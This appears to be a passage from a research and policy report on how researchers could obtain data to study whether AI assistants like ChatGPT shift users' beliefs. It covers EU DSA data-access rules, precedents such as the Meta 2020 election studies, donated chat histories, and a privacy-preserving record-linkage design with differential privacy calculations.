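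An expert named Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, objects that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its messaging. The Commission's power to investigate a system doesn't automatically give researchers a right to its data. As of February 2026, no court had interpreted how the DSA's definition of a search engine applies to generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

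The meaning of "data" is also disputed. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the rules for applying it define the term, and argues that companies narrow it to aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. A monthly count of political conversations would fit that description but be useless for a cohort study, which needs to measure how much exposure each person had.

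Article 40 also lets researchers obtain publicly accessible data without being vetted by a regulator. For ChatGPT, this probably means little more than conversations that users have chosen to share.

### The first applications

Experience with other companies suggests access will be slow. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe requesting TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received a rejection on February 19, 2026, having failed five of the seven conditions. Although both worked full time at universities, they could not prove that they were researchers because they had submitted documents in the wrong language. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving a university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start.

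In a September 2025 survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers said they planned to make a total of 602 applications for data access within a year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. By May 19, 2026, there had been 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that a Commission official said that month that no researcher had yet obtained access.

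Accounts from September conflict on whether regulators had approved any researcher's access to non-public data. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. Twelve days later, in conference notes titled *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reported Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, as saying that regulators had approved no applications for such data. Weller also found the catalogues in which companies describe their data superficial so far. No one has tested the vetted-access procedure on an AI assistant, and the first data on ChatGPT are unlikely to arrive before mid-2027.

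Applicants don't have to live in the EU, so an American team could use Article 40 to study European users, but not Americans. No US federal law appears to give researchers a comparable right. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first proposed in 2021, would have created one for large platforms. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make rules that require online services to give researchers information about online safety. How much this helps will depend on whether those rules cover chatbots and whether a gradual change in political beliefs counts as a safety matter.

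### Studies that depend on a company's permission

A company can study its own logs without any of these procedures. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations sampled at random from a week of Claude use. Outsiders could not have drawn this sample, but the study did not measure beliefs or include non-users. A company could measure beliefs by asking users in an A/B test what they believe. It would still choose the question, the definition of sycophancy and whether to publish, and its revenue might depend on the answer.

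Joint studies with academics are meant to reduce that conflict of interest. The main precedent is a set of experiments that Meta and 17 outside academics ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. The academics took no pay from Meta and had final control over the content of the papers, while Meta's staff handled the raw data. In one experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarization did not change significantly.

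Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. The academics could ask only about data they knew existed, and they relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data there was.

In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm after the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Those changes reduced the misinformation that the experiment's control group saw. Readers could therefore have concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm limits misinformation better than a chronological feed does, when the experiment had partly tested an emergency version.

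The random assignment was still sound, and the emergency changes don't show that the normal algorithm polarizes people, but they do make the result harder to generalize. A trial of an AI assistant could easily have a similar problem. If a company made its ordinary model less sycophantic halfway through, the difference between that model and a less agreeable one would shrink, and researchers who didn't know about the update would conclude that the assistant's agreeableness had little effect. A joint study therefore needs a complete changelog, preferably confirmed by monthly outside audits.

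Companies can also withdraw access they have granted. Goanta and Iamnitchi list several ways social media companies have cut back researchers' access, such as X's high fees and Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Researchers running a ten-year cohort study would be unwise to depend on a company's voluntary cooperation.

### Data that don't require the company's cooperation

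Donated chat histories are the most practical way for outsiders to link conversations to beliefs today. A participant downloads her history, gives it to the researchers and answers their survey. This works for any assistant that lets users export their conversations, whether or not the EU has designated it. But the files don't show the standing instructions behind each reply or which A/B test the participant was in, and conversations she deleted may be missing.

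The larger obstacle is recruiting enough donors. The cohort design that could detect the benchmark shift of 0.034 SD needed 14,600 people, half of them exposed, so about 7,300 would have to donate. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 52 of the 932 people who began the survey completed the donation. At that rate, about 131,000 people would have to begin the survey. Fewer donors would still be enough to estimate how reliable everyone else's survey answers are.

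Researchers can use public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, without recruiting participants. They can measure how often people mention immigration and study how assistants respond, and any reviewer can check the results. But researchers usually can't identify or interview the users, so they can't use these collections to determine whether anyone's beliefs changed. The collections also aren't representative samples of users.

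Researchers who build their own assistant, as in the basic income trial by Velez and colleagues, can record each participant's conversations and beliefs and the model versions they used. They can measure how a given degree of agreement from the assistant affects its users, but not how much agreement people get from the products they would otherwise choose. Few research teams could keep such an assistant competitive with ChatGPT for years.

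### Linking records without exposing conversations

Companies have good reasons not to hand over conversations. People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and they mention relatives who never agreed to take part in research. A few details about a job and a town can identify someone even after names are deleted. EU law gives political opinions special protection, and the European Commission requires applicants for personal data to state their legal basis and show they have assessed the risks.

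Fortunately, a cohort study needs very little of the text. For each person it needs the number of relevant conversations, how much the assistant agreed, and which model versions replied. Researchers could obtain these and link them to beliefs in five steps:

1. A survey organization interviews a panel and asks each member for permission to link their records.
2. Those who agree sign in to their assistant and approve the link. The company receives a random code for each person, which the survey organization also holds, so the two don't have to exchange names.
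3. The company runs a classifier that the researchers have specified on these people's conversations only. It produces one row of numbers per person.
4. An independent operator joins these rows to the survey answers in a secure computing environment. Researchers can run analyses there but can't copy the rows.
5. The operator checks every result before it leaves, and releases only results about groups.

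The EU's rules already allow for much of this. Where the regulator requires a secure environment, the European Commission wants the operator to give each researcher a personal login, record all access and supply enough computing power. The rules are also meant to let researchers combine a company's data with other data. A request covering 7,300 consenting users should be easier to justify as necessary and proportionate than one for everybody's conversations.

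Releasing only group results doesn't fully protect people. Suppose 100 people have an average of 60.0 on the immigration scale, and the same group without Ana has an average of 59.8. Anyone who sees both figures can work out Ana's answer:

(100 × 60.0) − (99 × 59.8) = 79.8

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each result, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from it. The noise can be small when the groups are large. Suppose the study compares average changes in belief between two groups of 7,300, and each person's change can be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. At a common setting (ε = 1, where changing one person's answers can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely), the formula is:

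typical noise = √2 × 200 ÷ (7,300 × ε) ≈ 0.04 points

The noise added to protect privacy would matter little compared with the benchmark effect of 0.85 points and its ordinary sampling error of about 0.30. But each further result reveals a little more about the participants. If researchers wanted 100 results under the same total privacy limit, divided equally among them, the noise in each would rise to about 4 points, more than four times the benchmark effect. Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance which few results they needed.

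Outsiders would also need to check the company's numbers. Some participants could donate their chat histories, which would show whether the company had left out conversations. Others could let reviewers read a sample of their conversations, so researchers could measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for each model version.

People who agree to all this will differ from those who refuse, perhaps because they trust AI companies more. If researchers obtain consent before randomly assigning people to different versions of an assistant, refusals won't bias the comparison between versions, although the result may not apply to people who refused. In a cohort study, where people choose their own exposure, researchers already have to deal with confounders, and consent adds another source of selection.
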